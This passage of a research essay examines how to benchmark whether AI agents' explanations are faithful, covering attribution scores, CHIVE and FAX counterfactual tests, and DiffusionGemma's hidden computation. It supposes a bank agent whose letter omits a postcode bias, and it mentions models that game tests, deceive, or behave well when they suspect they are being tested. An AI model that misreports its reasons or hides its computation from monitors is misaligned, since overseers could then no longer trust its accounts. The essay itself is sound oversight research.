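Attribution treats the agent's notes as text that may have influenced the agent, without assuming they are true, so that part of the third step is correct.

The scores still depend on how the model reacts when parts of its history are hidden. Gao replaced numbers with underscores and warned that this gives the model inputs unlike those it usually receives. He added that Shapley scores might not match how information actually flows inside the model. A gap score therefore compares the agent's letter with a second explanation, which may itself be wrong.

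A more practical limit is that both of Chen and colleagues' reference methods need the probability that the model assigned to the exact action it took. If the model's developer doesn't supply those probabilities, an outside auditor has to estimate them by sampling many responses to each altered history and counting how often the action occurs.

### Turning the gap into a number

One simple score would be the share of positive influence that comes from parts the explanation doesn't cite:

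$$\text{omitted share}=\frac{\sum_{i\notin E}\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_i\max(\phi_i,0)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of part $i$, and $E$ is the set of parts that the explanation cites.

Suppose three parts of a run push the bank's agent towards rejecting an applicant: a stored memory that her postcode is high-risk, the agent's own note repeating this, and a credit report with two missed payments. Without any of them, the probability of rejection is 0.10. Either the memory or the note adds 0.60, and having both adds no more than having one. The credit report always adds 0.20. The letter cites only the missed payments.

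| Method | Memory | Note | Credit report | Omitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Step by step, in the order above | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The same letter leaves out three-quarters of the influence or none of it, depending on the method. Leave-one-out also gives 75% if the analyst treats the memory and the note as one part, so the choice of parts matters as much as the formula. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that faithfulness also varies with the value function, because different value functions represent different interventions.

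Benchmark designers can fix these choices in advance and apply them to every agent. That makes the scores consistent, though not necessarily right, so it would also help to publish results under several reasonable choices and check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

Comparing models is harder because two agents given the same application may call different tools, so their histories have different parts. Researchers could give both agents the same recorded history and score only the next action, but then at least one agent would be explaining a run it didn't produce.

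More capable models may also draw on more sources. In one worked example, Gao found that the spread of Shapley scores rose from 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model to 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. The total rise is roughly the change from two equally important sources to three. If the pattern holds beyond this one example, a letter that gives two reasons will omit more of GPT-4's influences than of the older model's, even if both models choose their reasons equally honestly.

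### The cost of scoring a long run

Chen and colleagues' runs that simply carry out the user's task have a median of six parts. At most five of these come before the action, so exact Shapley values take at most 32 evaluations. Their longest run has 97 parts. If 96 of them come before the action, exact values would take about $8\times10^{28}$ evaluations. Explaining that action by sampling 25 random orders, as Yang and colleagues did for restaurant reviews, would take about 2,400 evaluations, compared with 97 for leave-one-out.

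Gao notes that scoring all the later actions in a single pass over each altered history reduces computation, and AttriCoT also does this. A benchmark could also score only a sample of actions, plus those that are hard to undo, such as sending the letter. With both measures, the amount of computation looks manageable for open models as long as the later steps are kept fixed. If the agent has to rerun its later steps, every evaluation includes new tool calls, and 2,400 evaluations per action would be hard to justify.

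### Influence without the right reason

The bank's agent might cite the credit report, and the report might have the highest score, even though it belongs to someone else with the same name. The omitted share would be low, but the letter would still be wrong about the applicant. The letter might also misstate what the agent took from the report. Scores for whole parts can't reveal either error.

Low influence is ambiguous too. Gao gave GPT-4 mathematics problems, changed one number in its reasoning by up to 3, and had it continue from there. On problems it had originally answered correctly, it still reached the right answer 68% of the time. The figure was 65% among problems that GPT-4 could solve only with written reasoning, so easy problems don't fully explain the result. A commenter suggested that the model treats the wrong number as a typo and carries on with the right one. If so, the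 original number can be a faithful part of the reasoning even though changing it has little effect. Another commenter proposed giving more weight to steps that would take the model more computation to reproduce. That seems sensible, but nobody in the discussion had a general way to measure that computation.

The best reply is to use the scores mainly to find omissions worth investigating. A match between the scores and the letter is much weaker evidence.

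### Models that learn the test

Developers who compete on a benchmark may train for it. Gao warned that Shapley attribution would not be sufficient as a training target or for models that deceive. The study that trained Llama models to match LIME scores supports the concern about training, because most of the gains disappeared under other attribution methods.

Training for better reasoning can work, though. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output. But a chain of thought that stated "reject" in its first line would also be informative about the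 output, whatever had caused the rejection. A developer who trains for agreement between reasoning and output therefore needs a separate test of what caused the output, preferably one that the training never used.

### Predicting what a policy will do

A rival approach tests an explanation by the predictions it supports. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) introduce CRAFTER-XAI-Bench in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, set in the open-world survival game Crafter. They trained three networks to play the game with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model then explains the networks' behaviour in 41 scenarios, which cover questions about why a network acted, what it would do if something changed, what would make it act differently, and what it plans to do.

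A second language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions, each naming a change to the game and the action the network will then take. The researchers make each change and run the network. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct, so it doesn't depend on a model judging whether the explanation sounds right.

Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, breaks a draft explanation into claims and tests them before showing it to the user. If one claim is that the network crafted a pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the network still crafts the pickaxe. FAX can use SHAP, among other tools, to write the draft, but it doesn't accept SHAP scores as confirmation because Kim and colleagues consider them potentially noisy.

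| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same, but reflects on its own draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Turning the tool outputs into good prose made them far more fluent but no more faithful. Asking the model to reconsider its draft didn't help either. Only the tests against the network improved faithfulness, and even then fewer than half of the predictions were correct.

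FAX has an advantage because it checks claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses for scoring. The benchmark also tests each explanation on its own predictions, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the faithfulness score alongside informativeness. Since one model explains another, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can explain itself.

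The setting was deliberately unfamiliar because, on standard tables of data, a language model can often predict another model's output from general knowledge of the task. It doesn't need a faithful explanation to guess that a bank will reject a loan applicant with huge debts.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* introduces CHIVE, which applies a similar test to language models. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for odd behaviour in them. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model made a coding error because of a function's misleading parameter names. A separate judge reviews the evidence, but the researchers use only the measured outcomes as correct answers because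 the written explanations may be partly wrong.

In the main evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's internal activity. The three tools were sparse autoencoders, models that answer questions about the activity, and models that describe it in words. None of them improved predictions over the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

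One tool correctly reported that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped explain the coding error. But other outputs missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. They usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

One of the researchers called this a fair test and counted it as evidence against the tools' usefulness, but he expected them to help more elsewhere. Every correct answer comes from editing a prompt, so anyone who can query the model could find the answer by making the same edit. Internal tools may help more when no realistic edit exists, such as when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

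CHIVE doesn't cover SHAP, which changes the input instead of reading internal activity. SHAP is therefore closer to the experiments that CHIVE uses as its standard, and it might do better than methods that read internal activity. Delaunay's results are a reason for caution, because SHAP scores alone didn't help the main predictor. Adding SHAP scores to CHIVE's predictors would directly test, with fairly little effort, whether attribution gives a reader any information that the transcript doesn't.

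The researchers also used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer, although their training included no hints. This is more encouraging than training on LIME scores, because the models learned from their actual behaviour.

Unlike the gap score, both prediction tests have a correct answer, which comes from running the model. They also suggest a more modest use for attribution, which is to search a long run for parts that may have mattered. Editing those parts can then show whether they did.

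### Measuring computation out of sight

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can calculate without showing readable text. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, and a person can read each token before the next calculation starts. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, fills a block of text with random tokens and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft along with vectors that people can't read directly.

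Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through a readable point. The table gives upper bounds on this depth for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

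The lower figure applies if the vectors can be translated into tokens, and the higher one if they can't. When the researchers restricted the vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, performance on coding, mathematics and science questions didn't fall. They then examined these tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Most tokens kept by the 3% rule were guesses at the final text in or near that position, but many kept by the eight-token rule were uninterpretable, so the case for the lower figure rests mainly on the 3% rule. Even the higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

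In separate tests, monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for later models trained differently.

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden computation a model's architecture allows. It doesn't measure how the model uses that capacity, so a model with low depth could still leave the postcode out of its letter. Depth doesn't simply follow size. For example, the larger Gemma 4 31B has a depth of only 13,750. The measure would be useful alongside an attribution score, partly because researchers need to compute it only once per model and an agent can't improve it by writing more convincing reasons.

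### What an agent benchmark would have to specify

A benchmark should first define what it compares. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that leaderboards declare whether they rank language models inside a shared set-up or complete systems, and under which conditions. If a test switches off the memory of the bank's agent, the agent can't draw on a stored prejudice about postcodes, and a good score would be weak evidence about the deployed system.

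The benchmark would then need rules for dividing a run into parts. Chen and colleagues ask for a common format that works across agent frameworks, covers causes far back in the run, allows for both single causes and chains of causes, and can accommodate new agents. They count a tool call and its result as one part. For attribution scores, the benchmark would also have to specify how it treats repeated information, what replaces a removed part, whether later steps stay fixed, which output it scores, and how large the sampling error is.

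The explanation also needs a definition. Raza and colleagues organise transparency around five questions: what to reveal, why, how, when and to whom. Timing matters especially here because the agent writes its notes before the decision and its letter afterwards. A developer looking for a bug also needs a different explanation from an applicant who wants to appeal. A single average across all these explanations would be hard to interpret.

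Known answers are probably the hardest part to get right. In one of Chen and colleagues' three sources, the labelled cause comes immediately before the action in at least half of the runs, so a program that always chose the previous part would be right at least half the time. The step-by-step method was right in 31% of that source's unsafe actions and 13% of its refusals. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines three public benchmarks for cues that could inflate a judge's score, and recommends reporting four tests for such cues beside the main result. A reasoning benchmark should report these tests too, and include runs with planted causes so that researchers can measure its diagnosticity.

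It would also need records complete enough for someone else to repeat the test. Raza and colleagues' version of the Minimal Explanation Packet includes hashes of the evidence, which are digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. For the bank, a hash would show whether the credit report on file has changed since the agent received it.

Finally, the scoring rule has to penalise padding. A letter that cites every document in the file has an omitted share of zero, so the benchmark should also count cited parts that had no influence. It should then test some of the agent's specific claims by changing the facts they mention and checking whether the decision changes as the letter implies.
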